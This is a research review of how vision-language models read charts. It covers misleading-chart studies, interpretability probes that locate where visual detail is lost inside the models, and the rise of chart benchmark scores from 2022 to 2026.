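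For each dataset, a model received one of five inputs: the numbers alone, the numbers with a blank image, the numbers with a wrong chart, the numbers with the correct chart, or the correct chart alone. There were 12,000 trials across two models. The data were synthetic and the axes had no labels, so the models could not rely on remembered facts about the data.

The correct chart helped on all three tasks, and it generally helped more when the pattern was harder to find. When there were four or five clusters, GPT-4.1 counted them correctly at least 2.3 times as often with the chart as without it, and Claude at least 1.7 times as often. The blank image didn't help, so the gain came from the content of the chart. When Claude miscounted five clusters, it was off by more than one 51% of the time with the numbers alone and 8% of the time with the correct chart.

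Accuracy was lowest with the wrong chart. For the clusters, this chart showed a single cloud of points, and both models tended to report two clusters however many the numbers contained. They pointed out the mismatch between the chart and the numbers in only 7 of 800 trials. For the parabolas, a chart with a straight line cut the number of correct answers by more than half.

In these trials the models answered from the picture rather than the numbers, whereas the models in bluffbench answered from their own beliefs rather than the picture. The evidence competing with the picture was probably weaker in these trials. A language model can tell little about the overall shape from a shuffled list of 120 points, so an image can easily change its answer. It already has a firm expectation about a familiar dataset, so an image is less likely to change its answer there.

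The chart didn't always lead to the right description. When the data included only three points past the peak of a parabola, Claude called the curve logarithmic, logistic or sigmoid in 91% of its answers with the correct chart and in 25% with only the numbers. This was a misreading, although a curve that has barely begun to fall looks like one that levels off.

### Charts that mislead

A misleading chart shows correct data in a form that suggests a wrong conclusion. Common examples are a truncated axis, which starts above zero, and an inverted axis, which runs upside down. Such charts mislead because readers expect the usual conventions, for instance that higher points mean larger values.

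In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 questions about misleading charts. The models answered 26.4% correctly on average, about the same as guessing (25.6%). They scored 23.8 points higher on a set of ordinary charts. On CALVI, a test of misleading charts, human accuracy dropped from 80% on the ordinary charts to 39% on the misleading ones, and model accuracy dropped from 52% to 24%.

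The researchers read the reasoning that three of the models wrote out for a sample of 30 misleading charts. The misleading design caused 14 to 18 wrong answers per model, and arithmetic mistakes caused only three or four, so the models were not simply guessing.

The chart designs that mislead models most differ from those that mislead people most. Charts that represent values by area misled the models most, with 7.4% correct, while people scored 91.5%. On charts with two different vertical axes, the models scored 35.5% and people 16.1%. Both comparisons rest on fewer than ten charts, so the exact figures are unreliable.

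Remembered facts can help a model answer correctly when a chart is misleading. Models were more accurate on misleading real-world charts, at 34.7%, than on misleading charts with synthetic data. Tonglet and colleagues identified 22 real-world questions that could be answered from general knowledge. GPT-4o got 50% of them right without the image and 77% with it. Recall can't help when the data are new, which is when people most need a chart.

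Newer models do better on misleading charts but still score lower on them than on ordinary ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 19 models, scored 39.9% on the misleading charts and 71.8% on the ordinary ones. GPT-5 scored 55.9% and 89.5%.

### Which fixes worked

Tonglet and colleagues tried six fixes on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four kept the chart and added text to the question: a warning that named the design flaw, a list of the axis labels, a table of the data that the model had extracted from the chart, or both the labels and the table. None of the four produced a significant improvement. Even the warning, which required somebody to have already identified the flaw, added at most 4.9 points.

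Replacing the misleading chart worked better. In one method, the model extracted the chart's data into a table, and a text-only model answered from the table alone. This raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15 to 20 points, to between 40% and 44%. But it lowered two of the models' accuracy on ordinary charts by up to 8.5 points, because errors in the extracted table carried over into the answers. In the other method, a program redrew the chart from the extracted table with standard settings. Two of the three models improved significantly on misleading charts, and none got significantly worse on ordinary ones.

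Both methods depend on extracting the table correctly. One of the models did so for 81% of the charts with truncated axes, where the numbers on the axis are still right, but for only 15% of those with inverted axes and none of those with two vertical axes. The methods are also of little use to a stronger model. With GPT-5 mini, answering from the table lowered accuracy by 9 points on misleading charts and 20 on ordinary ones, because a weaker text model then answered the question.

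Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, measured the effect of each design more precisely. They drew 800 pairs of charts, each pair with the same data, one chart faithful and the other misleading. The same question accompanied both, with seven ordered options, for example from "strong decrease" to "strong increase". If G is the number of the correct option, O the model's answer to the faithful chart and M its answer to the misleading one, then each pair contributes

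|M − G| − |O − G|

and the average over all pairs is the Deception Score. If the right option is 3, and a model chooses 4 for the faithful chart and 6 for the misleading one, the pair contributes 3 − 1 = 2. Subtracting the error on the faithful chart keeps ordinary misreadings out of the score. The score has a blind spot, though, because a model that gives the same answer to every chart scores zero.

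Inverted axes misled the models by far the most. GPT-4o scored 1.97 on them and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.19. A model would score 2 if, on half the charts, it mistook a moderate increase for a moderate decrease, which is four options away, and it read the other half as well as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.18, so the mistake is avoidable. Stretching or squashing a chart had little effect on most of the ten models.

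To address this, Mahbub and colleagues had a model first write a structured description of the chart, including its data and the range and properties of its axes, and then answer from both the description and the image. The overall Deception Score fell from 0.50 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.10 to 0.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B.

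Unlike in the earlier study, keeping the image did not prevent an improvement. One likely reason is that the description records how the axes run, which a plain data table leaves out. The instructions never mention deception, but the description has an optional field for "visual warnings", which gives some hint of it.

In some of the remaining errors, the description was wrong, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash identified a truncated axis but recorded the wrong value for one country. In the rest, the axis was correctly described as inverted, but the model still reported the trend as it appeared in the picture. GPT-4o's score on inverted axes remained at 1.35 even with the fix.

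## Where the visual information is lost inside the model

A vision-language model can lose a visual detail in three places. The vision encoder may never capture it, for example because two lines run too close together. The projection layer may drop it before it reaches the language model. Or the language model may receive the detail and still give the wrong answer. Fixing the error requires knowing which of these happened, because further training of the language model cannot recover a detail that never reached it.

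### Linear probes and activation patching

A linear probe is a simple classifier used to test whether a model's internal vectors contain a given piece of information, such as whether two circles overlap. An experimenter runs thousands of pictures through the model, stores the vectors from one layer, and trains the classifier to predict "overlap" or "no overlap" from them. For a vector h, the probe computes Wh + b, which gives one score per possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts W and b but leaves the model unchanged. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on new pictures.

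Probes at different points can narrow down where a detail goes missing when the model's answer is wrong:

| Where the detail is lost | Probe before the projection layer | Probe after the projection layer |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Fails | Fails |
| Projection layer | Succeeds | Fails |
| Language model | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Neither a probe's success nor its failure is conclusive. A successful probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples of a single question, and it may rely on features the language model ignores. A probe can also miss information that is present if the model stores it in a form a linear classifier cannot read or spreads it over several vectors.

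Probes can also score well without detecting what they are meant to detect. In pilot tests for *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, a probe scored almost perfectly at some patches by outputting whatever colour the patch contained, without finding the node in question. The researchers solved this by adding pictures without that node and requiring the probe to label the node as absent.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The experimenter runs the model on two pictures that differ in one respect, such as the ferry chart with the summer bar at 70 and then at 60. During the second run, the experimenter replaces the vectors around the bar with those from the first run. If the model now answers 70, those vectors carry the height and the model relies on them. As a control, the experimenter also replaces vectors elsewhere in the picture.

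Both methods need access to a model's internal vectors, which outsiders do not have for GPT, Claude or Gemini. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, tested almost entirely on simple pictures drawn by a program. Larger models may lose information elsewhere, and so may small models when they read real charts, which have more text and less regular layouts.

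### Overlapping circles and crossing lines

After finding that models failed at BlindTest, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues probed two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters and Phi-3.5 with 4.2 billion. They used the two simplest tasks, judging whether two circles overlap and counting how often two lines cross, and generated 11,100 circle pictures and 6,300 line pictures. They averaged each picture's patch vectors into one vector and trained a probe on these averages.

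The probes were at least 99.47% accurate before the projection layer and at least 99.58% after it. The models' own answers were right for 73% and 84% of the circle pictures. They were right for 33% and 38% of the line pictures, where guessing would score 33%. The researchers concluded that the language models have the information they need but fail to turn it into the right words.

A probe trained only on circles with a gap or overlap of 5% of their diameter was also right about every pair at 25%, so it had not simply memorised its training pictures. A probe trained on larger gaps and overlaps did poorly on the smaller ones. A language model may fail on nearly touching circles for a similar reason, if it learned what "overlapping" looks like mostly from clear cases.

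A comparison of two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision also suggests that the information is lost in the language model. The 72-billion-parameter version uses the same vision encoder as the smallest one. On the circled-letter task, the large version was right 46% of the time, and 72% when three spaces separated the letters. The small version never scored above 32%.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues argue that if the encoders of the smallest models capture enough visual information, those of larger and commercial models probably do too. This is plausible for circles and lines on a blank background, but the argument is weaker for small print or an arrowhead a few pixels wide.

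### Points in a scatter plot

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) carried out a similar search on scatter plots in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*. Their test, FUGU, has 3,968 questions about 768 plots with 1 to 16 points each. Each point has its own combination of shape and colour and sits at whole-number coordinates. The questions ask for the number of points, the position of one point, the distance between two, the highest, lowest, leftmost or rightmost point, and the average position.

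Of the three models tested, LLaMA-3.2 11B averaged 55.0%, LLaVA-OneVision 7B 55.7% and InternVL3 14B 69.3%. All three always counted a single point correctly and never counted 16 points correctly.

LLaMA and InternVL3 often wrote down the coordinates of the points before calculating with them. LLaMA's coordinates were 91% accurate on the simplest plots and 20% on the most crowded. The researchers therefore wrote the true coordinates into the beginning of the answer and let the model continue. LLaMA and LLaVA improved substantially but did not reach 100%. InternVL3 changed little, since its own coordinates were already nearly perfect. Most of the errors thus came from reading the positions rather than from the arithmetic that followed.

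The probes recovered the positions perfectly from the vision encoders of all three models, even for coordinate pairs absent from the probes' training. Inside the language model, probe accuracy dropped sharply for LLaVA and never reached the encoder's level for LLaMA. It stayed fairly high for InternVL3, the model that did best on the questions. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the errors arise in the handoff from vision to language.

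"Handoff" covers both the projection layer and how the language model uses its output, and the experiment does not fully separate the two. As the paper acknowledges, the language model may also process the positions into a form that a linear probe cannot read, so lower probe accuracy does not necessarily mean that the positions are lost. Each probe learned to find one particular point, such as the red square, whereas the model has to work out from the question which point to look for. Some of its errors may therefore come from failing to match the words to the right vectors.

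Activation patching suggests one reason this is hard. At the start of the encoder, swapping the vectors of the patches that contained points was enough to swap the model's answer. In deeper layers, swapping only those vectors worked less well, and so did swapping only the vectors of the other patches. The information had spread across patches, so a language model has to gather it from many vectors.

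A second set of tests used plots with 16 to 128 points and questions about the overall pattern: whether the correlation was above 0.5, which of two clusters a point belonged to, which type of curve fitted best, and where the outlier was. The models never listed coordinates unprompted on these tasks. When the researchers supplied the true coordinates, accuracy fell on all four tasks, although the models still had the picture. This fits the finding by Li, Sun and Wattenberg that models counted clusters better with a chart than from the numbers alone. Exact coordinates help with a question about one or two points, but a list of 128 pairs seems to distract a model from a pattern visible in the picture.

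### Arrows between nodes

In network diagrams, the information is harder to find even in the encoder. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* tested mainly Qwen3-VL-8B, first on drawings of five nodes joined by coloured arrows, then on flowcharts edited to control the same features. The model could name an arrow's colour but did little better than chance at identifying its direction.

| Question | Guessing | Five-node diagrams | Flowcharts |
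|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the arrow between A and B? | 12.5% | 80.6% | 78.6% |
| Is there an arrow between A and B? | 50% | 81.2% | 53.0% |
| Which way does it point? | 50% | 53.9% | 50.0% |
| Is there a path of several arrows? | 50% | 55.9% | 50.0% |

A score of exactly 50.0% is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

On the five-node diagrams, probes could predict a node's colour and shape from the encoder's vectors near that node. They could predict the number of nodes or arrows from almost any vector, including those for the blank background. For facts about a particular arrow, probe accuracy stayed close to chance at every position, even in the encoder's last layers. The projection layer made little difference to these results.

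These facts were much easier to read from the vectors for the words of the question. Probe accuracy jumped at the words that named the two nodes, which suggests that the language model gathers information about an arrow once the question identifies the relevant one. Such a fact may not be in any single patch, because it depends on both ends of the arrow.

The probes detected the arrow's direction there, although the model's answers about it were close to guesses. For paths of several arrows, the probes did only slightly better than guessing, which is weak evidence. The researchers counted any score above guessing as a success, and they summarized each layer by its score at the best position in the picture. Each test set for a two-answer question had 200 pictures, so random guessing would typically score 3 or 4 percentage points above or below 50%. The best of several hundred positions could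 therefore beat 50% by several points through luck.

The researchers also tested whether the model used the information the probes had found. They replaced the vectors at the positions where probes succeeded with an average vector, and compared this with replacing the same number of randomly chosen vectors. In the encoder's last tested layer, the targeted replacement lowered accuracy by 56 points more than the random one on node shapes and by 33 points more on arrow colours. The test was uninformative for direction and paths because the model's accuracy was already near chance, so only the probes support the claim that the model encodes direction but fails to use it.

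### How a model reads a bar correctly

Niu and colleagues used activation patching to trace how Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B arrive at correct readings of the plain bar charts described earlier.

They made pairs of charts that differed in one thing, such as the height of a bar. Running the model on the altered chart, they copied in some of the vectors from the original and measured how far its preference moved back towards the original answer. If M is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered one, the measure is

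R = (M_patched − M_altered) / (M_original − M_altered).

A value of 0 means the copied vectors made no difference, and a value of 1 means they fully restored the preference for the original answer.

Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 take a bar's height mainly from where the bar ends. When a bar had changed by one tick, copying the vectors at its changed top gave an R of 0.78 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.94 in InternVL3.5. Copying the vectors of the unchanged body gave 0.33 and 0.49, although the body covered more than twice as many vectors.

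Copying the legend's vectors had a strong effect only in the first layers of the language model, and the effect faded sooner than it did for the bar or the axis. By the middle layers, part of the legend's information had passed to the words in the question that named the series. After the researchers restored the legend, resetting the vectors for those words cut R from 0.97 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.91 to 0.70 in InternVL3.5. Resetting the vectors for the category name or for other bars had little or no effect. As with the arrows, the language model seems to collect the information it needs from the picture at the words of the question.

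The last experiment tested whether the models combine a bar's height with the scale of the axis. For example, a bar might have a value of 30 on the first chart. On the second chart the bar is one tick taller and has a value of 35. On the third it has its original height, but the numbers on the axis are twice as large, so its value is 60. Niu and colleagues copied the bar's vectors from the second chart and the axis vectors from the third into a run on the first chart. A model that calculates the value from height and scale should then answer 70, a value that appears on none of the three charts.

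InternVL3.5 preferred the combined answer in 99.6% of such cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 90.8%. This is strong evidence that the models do something like the calculation from pixels to value, rather than simply recognising the look of a whole chart.

The researchers used only the 4,903 of 10,000 sets of four charts that both models had read correctly, so the experiments show how a successful reading works but not where reading fails. The pass rates on this first check offer a hint. Qwen2.5-VL read both charts of a pair correctly about 95% of the time when the bar's height changed, but only 72% of the time when the axis scale changed. InternVL3.5 read both correctly 85% of the time when the axis scale changed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also found that models picked out the right bar but then failed to line it up with the axis.

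### Evidence that the encoder also loses detail

The experiments so far mostly point to losses after the encoder. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* that the encoder is also a critical limit. They studied CLIP, an encoder used in many open models and trained to match pictures with their captions. Given a chart and several captions with different values, CLIP picked the right caption 25.5% of the time on average, compared with 21.3% for guessing.

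CLIP's vectors contain useful information about charts that caption matching could not bring out. Liu and colleagues found this by attaching a language model to CLIP and training the combination on 250,000 chart examples while keeping the encoder fixed. On yes-or-no questions about simple charts, CLIP alone scored 48.6%, slightly below guessing, while the 13-billion-parameter combination scored 78.4%. The same training failed when the encoder started with random weights. Earlier researchers had often taken such low scores from CLIP as a sign that it loses the information.

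The researchers then retrained CLIP on about 8 million examples, including captions with deliberately wrong values. The new encoder raised the average score on chart benchmarks by 2.6 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and by 5.0 points for one with 3.8 billion. Even after 800,000 training examples from a single benchmark, a gap of 1 to 4 points remained between the old and new encoders.

A better encoder thus helps, but much less than training the language model to use the old one, which had raised the larger model's average from 25.9% to 53.2%. The gains from the better encoder were largest on computer-generated charts, at 7.1 points on one benchmark for the larger model, and were only 1.9 points on ChartQA. The encoder accepts images of only 336 by 336 pixels, far smaller than current models accept, so these figures may not apply to newer models.

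Detail that is too fine can also disappear before or inside the encoder, as happened with the striped patterns described earlier. *ResVision* changes how a picture is resized and lets the model inspect parts of it while still seeing the rest. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, this raised the average accuracy of four models from 42.3% to 78.1% at telling fine details apart, but only from 40.0% to 50.7% at visual tracking.

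With better input, the models could evidently answer many of the questions about fine detail. They improved less on tracking, just as doubling the resolution did little to help models follow a spiral in the tests by Hong, Kim and colleagues. The encoder may lose the information in some kinds of picture and the language model in others. The encoder preserves large shapes on a blank background but may lose fine texture, while following a line seems to need more than a sharp picture.

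On present evidence, the projection layer is the least likely place for the loss, since probing on circles, lines and diagrams found little change across it. But a probe tests only for the one fact it was trained on. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes a broader check, in which a second model is trained to reconstruct the encoder's original vectors from the projected ones. The squared distance between each original vector and its reconstruction indicates which patches lost information. A large distance may not affect chart reading, because the lost information may be irrelevant to the question.

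### Whether the design of the models sets a limit

Tartaglini and colleagues trained their three models on 100,000 examples of the FUGU tasks. This raised accuracy by 19 to 24 points, but only to between 78% and 86%, which they took as a sign of "fundamental architectural constraints" in current models.

Their additional results weaken that claim. After training, with no change to its design, InternVL3 reached 93.7% on the five basic tasks, with 100% on counting and 99.2% on positions. Much of the remaining gap came from the questions about overall patterns. On the correlation question, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the trained LLaMA all scored between 81% and 85%. Such different models may have scored alike because it is hard for anyone to see whether a correlation is just above or just below 0.5.

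Among the stronger models, GPT-5 gave the points' positions correctly 100% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99.6%. But GPT-5 found the average position in only 19.7% of cases, which can hardly be because it failed to see the points. If the study's limit of 1,000 tokens per answer also applied to GPT-5, the model may have used them all on reasoning before it gave a result.

The companies do not publish how these two models are built, so the models might avoid the supposed constraint through a different design. That does not explain why Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 read plain bar charts almost perfectly, because both consist of a vision encoder, a projection layer and a language model.

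Scores on BlindTest have also risen too much for the models' errors to come from a fixed limit. Hugging Face's model card *Qwen3.5 27B* gives about 97% for Qwen3.5 models, up from 79.5% for the largest Qwen3-VL. However, BlindTest has been public since 2024 and its pictures are easy to generate, so some of the gain may come from training on similar ones. The newer models still have trouble with less familiar drawings. On BabyVision, Alibaba Cloud reports 22.2% for the largest Qwen3-VL and two scores, 43.3% and 52.3%, for the largest Qwen3.5.

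## How chart benchmark scores rose from 2022 to 2026

Scores on chart questions have risen steeply, as BlindTest scores have. The rise appears on ChartQA (2022), CharXiv (2024), ChartQAPro (2025) and ChartMuseum (2025). How much of the rise reflects better chart reading depends on the questions and how graders mark the answers.

### Charts, questions and graders

ChartQA takes its bar, line and pie charts from websites such as Statista, a statistics portal, and the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Its test set has 2,490 questions about 1,509 charts. People wrote 1,250 of the questions, and language models generated the rest. Graders accept numeric answers within the usual 5% tolerance.

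The charts in CharXiv are harder to read. They are 2,323 figures from research papers in eight scientific fields, often with many lines or several panels. Graduate students wrote five questions for each figure with help from a language model. Descriptive questions ask what a figure contains, while reasoning questions require combining several pieces of visual information. The CharXiv scores that developers quote usually cover only the reasoning questions.

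ChartQAPro, the successor to ChartQA, has 1,341 charts, including infographics and dashboards (pages that combine several charts). Its researchers wrote the 1,948 questions together with vision-language models, then checked them by hand. Some questions are part of a conversation, some are hypothetical, and some can't be answered from the chart, which the model has to recognise.

ChartMuseum contains 1,162 researcher-written questions about 928 charts. The questions fall into four types, described on the ChartMuseum website. Textual questions can be answered almost entirely from the words and numbers on the chart. Visual questions are easiest to answer from the drawing, for example by comparing unlabelled marks or following a line. Of the other two types, one can be answered either way and the other requires both text and visuals.

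For both CharXiv and ChartMuseum, a language model marks each response right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. This works because the reference answers are mostly printed values or the results of comparisons, so the grader seldom has to decide whether an estimate is close enough.

On ChartMuseum, people answered 93% of all questions correctly and 98.2% of the visual ones. In *CHART-6*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) gave 50 people questions from a sample of 125 ChartQA questions with numerical answers. GPT-4V, tested in spring 2024, scored 6 points lower than people, which was within the margin of error, but this comparison left out questions that it never answered in the required format. Counting answers in the wrong format as incorrect widened the gap to 26 points.

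### From release to 2026

ChartQA was the first of the four benchmarks to become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 90.8% by mid-2024, and Garre and colleagues put the leading models of July 2026 at 88% to slightly over 90%.

Scores on the other three benchmarks rose much further after release. The table compares each benchmark's best score at release with the results Anthropic reported in June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as the public model Claude Fable 5. With tools, the model could crop the image and run Python code on it.

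| Benchmark | Best at release | Mythos 5, no tools | Mythos 5, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 47.1% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| ChartQAPro | 55.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2025) | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| ChartMuseum | about 63% (2025) | 85.9% | 93.2% |

On CharXiv, the share of wrong answers fell from 53% to 11% without tools. A Google model card from November 2025 listed Gemini 3 Pro at 81.4% correct, so most of the improvement came within about a year and a half of the benchmark's release. The card later went offline, but Kellogg (2025) copied its figures in *Bluesky Thread*.

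Garre and colleagues list the best scores without tools in July 2026 as 93% on CharXiv, 86% on ChartMuseum and 72% on ChartQAPro. The last two match Mythos 5's scores without tools. The CharXiv score is closer to Mythos 5's score with tools, so it may also have involved tools. Either way, the best CharXiv score had roughly doubled in two years.

The old and new scores are not perfectly comparable. Anthropic ran its models at their highest reasoning effort and averaged five attempts. It also replaced the original graders of CharXiv and ChartMuseum, both OpenAI models, with its own Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the grader probably has little effect when the grader only compares a short answer with a reference, and it could not explain the 40-point rise on CharXiv.

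Mythos 5 with tools matched the human average of 93% on ChartMuseum. People did better on the visual questions than on the benchmark as a whole, whereas the models tested when ChartMuseum came out scored about 90% on the textual questions and much lower on the visual ones. An overall score of 86% or 93% is not enough to tell whether models still do worse on the visual questions.

### What a high score leaves open

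Many questions in these benchmarks don't require estimating a value. As noted earlier, a reader could answer 81% of ChartQA's human-written questions from printed text. CharXiv and ChartMuseum have more visual questions, but their reference answers are still mostly labels or comparisons. A model can find the highest of six curves without being able to estimate its value. A score of 89% on CharXiv is therefore good evidence that a model can find information in a crowded scientific figure, but weak evidence that it can read a number off an unlabelled axis.

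Faulty reference answers limit how high a model can score. Garre and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors on older benchmarks to defects in the answer key, but they do not say what share of the answers is faulty. If 5% were wrong, a model that read every chart perfectly would score about 95%, and the difference between 91% and 93% would mean very little. Garre and colleagues work for Surge AI, which was introducing a competing benchmark, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of the old ones.

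Scores on ChartQAPro seem to have stopped rising at a much lower level than scores on the other benchmarks. Without tools, Claude Mythos Preview scored 71.2% and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 71.6%. With tools, the older model did slightly better, 73.6% against 72.9%. Between the same two models, scores without tools rose by 5 points on ChartMuseum and by nearly 3 on CharXiv. Tools added 7 points to Mythos 5's score on ChartMuseum but only about 1 on ChartQAPro.

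If the remaining mistakes on ChartQAPro came from misreading small details, cropping and enlarging the image should have helped there too. Some may come from the grading, since Anthropic used fixed rules rather than a language model, and such rules can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Others may come from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. The scores alone cannot show how much each contributes, but a benchmark can evidently stop separating the best models while their scores are still well below 100%.

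Training on test material could also raise scores. The charts come from public websites and papers, and the benchmarks are public. A model may have been trained on a question with its answer, or on the paper that a CharXiv figure comes from, whose text often states the figure's main result. Researchers can check for this by removing the charts. When Li, Miao and colleagues did this, GPT-4o lost most of its ChartQA score, so memory explained little of that score. This result covers one older model and the oldest of the four benchmarks.

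Models also improved on new material, so training on the test questions cannot fully explain the rise in scores. GPT-5.6 scored about twice as high as GPT-4o on the Knossos diagrams, which could not have been in either model's training data.

Developers have begun to report a different test. The image tests in Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 include Chartography, the set of 100 professional charts on which no model exceeded 45% in July. They no longer include CharXiv, ChartQAPro or ChartMuseum. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% on Chartography without tools and 86.2% with them.

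Google DeepMind also uses Chartography in its Gemini 4 announcement, whose table has no CharXiv score. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 72.5%, Gemini 4 Argon 71.6%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 71.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. The table does not show whether the models had tools. Its score for Fable 5.1, 46.2%, is much closer to Anthropic's figure without tools than with them, so the other scores are probably also without tools. If so, the best score on this test rose by more than 27 points within months.

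### Tests designed for people

Psychologists and visualization researchers have their own tests of chart reading. People's answers to these tests provide a human average and show how hard each question is. The best known is the VLAT, which several of the studies above used. Its 53 multiple-choice questions cover 12 kinds of chart. Thirty-four questions have four options, 3 have three, and 16 are true-or-false.

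Because guessing alone would get about a third of them right, the VLAT corrects for it. If R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options per question, then

corrected score = R − W / (C − 1).

A wrong answer loses a third of a point on a four-option question and a whole point on a true-or-false question, so a guesser scores near zero. A skipped question loses no points. In the original study, 200 people scored between about 10 and 44.

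CALVI, the test of misleading charts, has 45 "trick" questions about charts with design flaws, such as an inappropriate scale, and 15 ordinary questions for comparison. The answer options may include that the question can't be answered from the chart. In the original study, 497 people each answered the ordinary questions and 15 randomly chosen trick questions. Their scores on the trick questions ranged from 0% to 93%.

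*Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests* (Pandey and Ottley, 2025) gave both tests to four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model with 11 billion parameters. Each model was asked every question ten times, in random order. Claude did best on the VLAT with 67.9%, or about 36 of 53 questions. Corrected for guessing, its score would be between 20 and 32, depending on which questions it missed and how many it skipped. The human average of 28.82 is within that range.

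Scores varied by task and chart type. The models identified trends correctly 75–80% of the time, compared with 70% for people, but found anomalies (points that break the pattern) in only 25–30% of cases. They scored 76–96% on line charts and 18.6–61.4% on bubble charts, which show two values by position and a third by area.

No model scored above 30.0% on CALVI, where people averaged 39%. The comparison is slightly uneven because each model answered all 45 trick questions, while each person answered only 15. The result still agrees with Tonglet and colleagues' findings.

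The models also differed in how often they skipped questions when unsure. In pilot tests, none skipped a question unless the instructions explicitly mentioned that option. Once they did, Gemini skipped 22.5% of the questions and the other models 7–8%. Frequent skipping lowers accuracy, but the VLAT's own scoring would give a skipped question a higher score than a wrong answer.

Newer models do far better on the VLAT. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) asked Claude 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 each of the 53 questions 120 times. It counted a model as better than people on a question if the model beat the human average by more than 5 percentage points or was always right. Claude was better on 40 questions, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were each better on 47. The older models that Hong, Seto and colleagues tested managed 14 and 15.

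The VLAT dates from 2016, so its questions have had a decade to spread across the Internet. On reVLAT, a version with artificial data, GPT-5 got only about half of the questions right. The gap between that result and GPT-5.2's VLAT score may be partly due to memorization of the original charts, but GPT-5.2 is also a newer model, and the reVLAT study let models decline to answer.

### Different questions trip up people and models

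A model can reach the human average and still fail on questions that people find easy. Verma and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving eight models, from small open ones to GPT-4V, six tests designed or adapted for people, including the VLAT, CALVI and the ChartQA sample. Each model answered all 851 questions ten times.

For each question, the researchers calculated the share of people who answered correctly and the share of the model's attempts that were correct, then computed the correlation between the two across all the questions in a test. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same questions were hard for the model and for people, and 0 would mean that there was no relation. To estimate how high the correlation could realistically go, they split the human participants into random halves and compared the halves with each other. These correlations were between 0.89 and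 1.00, so people agree almost perfectly about which questions are hard.

Of all the models, GPT-4V made errors most like people's, but the resemblance was not close. Its correlation with people was 0.38 on the VLAT, 0.31 on CALVI and 0.55, its highest, on a test with bar, line and scatter plots. These figures count answers in the wrong format as mistakes. That matters a great deal for the weaker models, one of which gave a usable answer only 32% of the time. But leaving such answers out did not bring any model near the human level of agreement.

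A person who can answer the hard questions on the VLAT can normally answer the easy ones, so a single score describes that person's ability fairly well. GPT-4's abilities were far less even in Bendeck and Stasko's test, so a model of that kind that scores above the human average may still fail at tasks an average person can do.

All eight models in Verma and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may be higher now. However, the 2026 analysis of reVLAT errors suggests that some differences remain.

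### The simple drawings of 2024, tested again

Kim, Shimose and colleagues (2026) re-ran four of BlindTest's seven tasks on newer models in *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration*, while developing a method to improve the models' scores. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered images. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with its reasoning mode turned off.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
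|---|---|---|---|
| Count line crossings | 8.2% | 66.3% | 73.0% |
| Name the circled letter | 61.1% | 76.1% | 78.8% |
| Count subway paths | 49.6% | 59.7% | 60.0% |
| Count overlapping shapes | 36.4% | 65.1% | 50.4% |
| Average | 38.8% | 66.8% | 65.6% |

The two models from 2025 did much better than GPT-4o but still got about a third of the answers wrong. On line crossings, Claude Sonnet 4 scored below the 75% reported in the BlindTest study for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's 8.2% is far below both the 42% on the BlindTest project page and the 33% expected from guessing. The lower scores don't necessarily mean the models became worse, since differences in question wording or image selection can change scores a great deal. Comparisons between separate studies are therefore only a rough guide to progress.

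The failures were also easier to fix than the first results suggested. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had found that worked examples did not help, but when Kim and colleagues showed Gemini examples of intersections next to the test image, its accuracy on line crossings rose from 73.0% to 90.5%.

Qwen3.5's model card reports a higher score than any of these. Published BlindTest scores for the strongest commercial models of 2026 are hard to find, so their performance on these drawings has to be judged from similar tests.

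In October 2025, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues asked each student in a graduate AI course for problems that looked easy to a person but that the leading chatbots got wrong (*Blind-Spots-Bench*, 2026). Of the 235 problems they kept, about 43 combine an image with a question that needs a written answer. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9%, GPT-5.5 58.7% and the largest Qwen3.5 model about 48%. No model exceeded 60% on counting objects in images.

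These scores look low because the students chose problems that chatbots got wrong, and the researchers then removed those that models solved easily. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 66.9% means it solved two thirds of a set of problems that the previous autumn's models had failed. The set has only 43 questions, so the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.5 is three or four questions.

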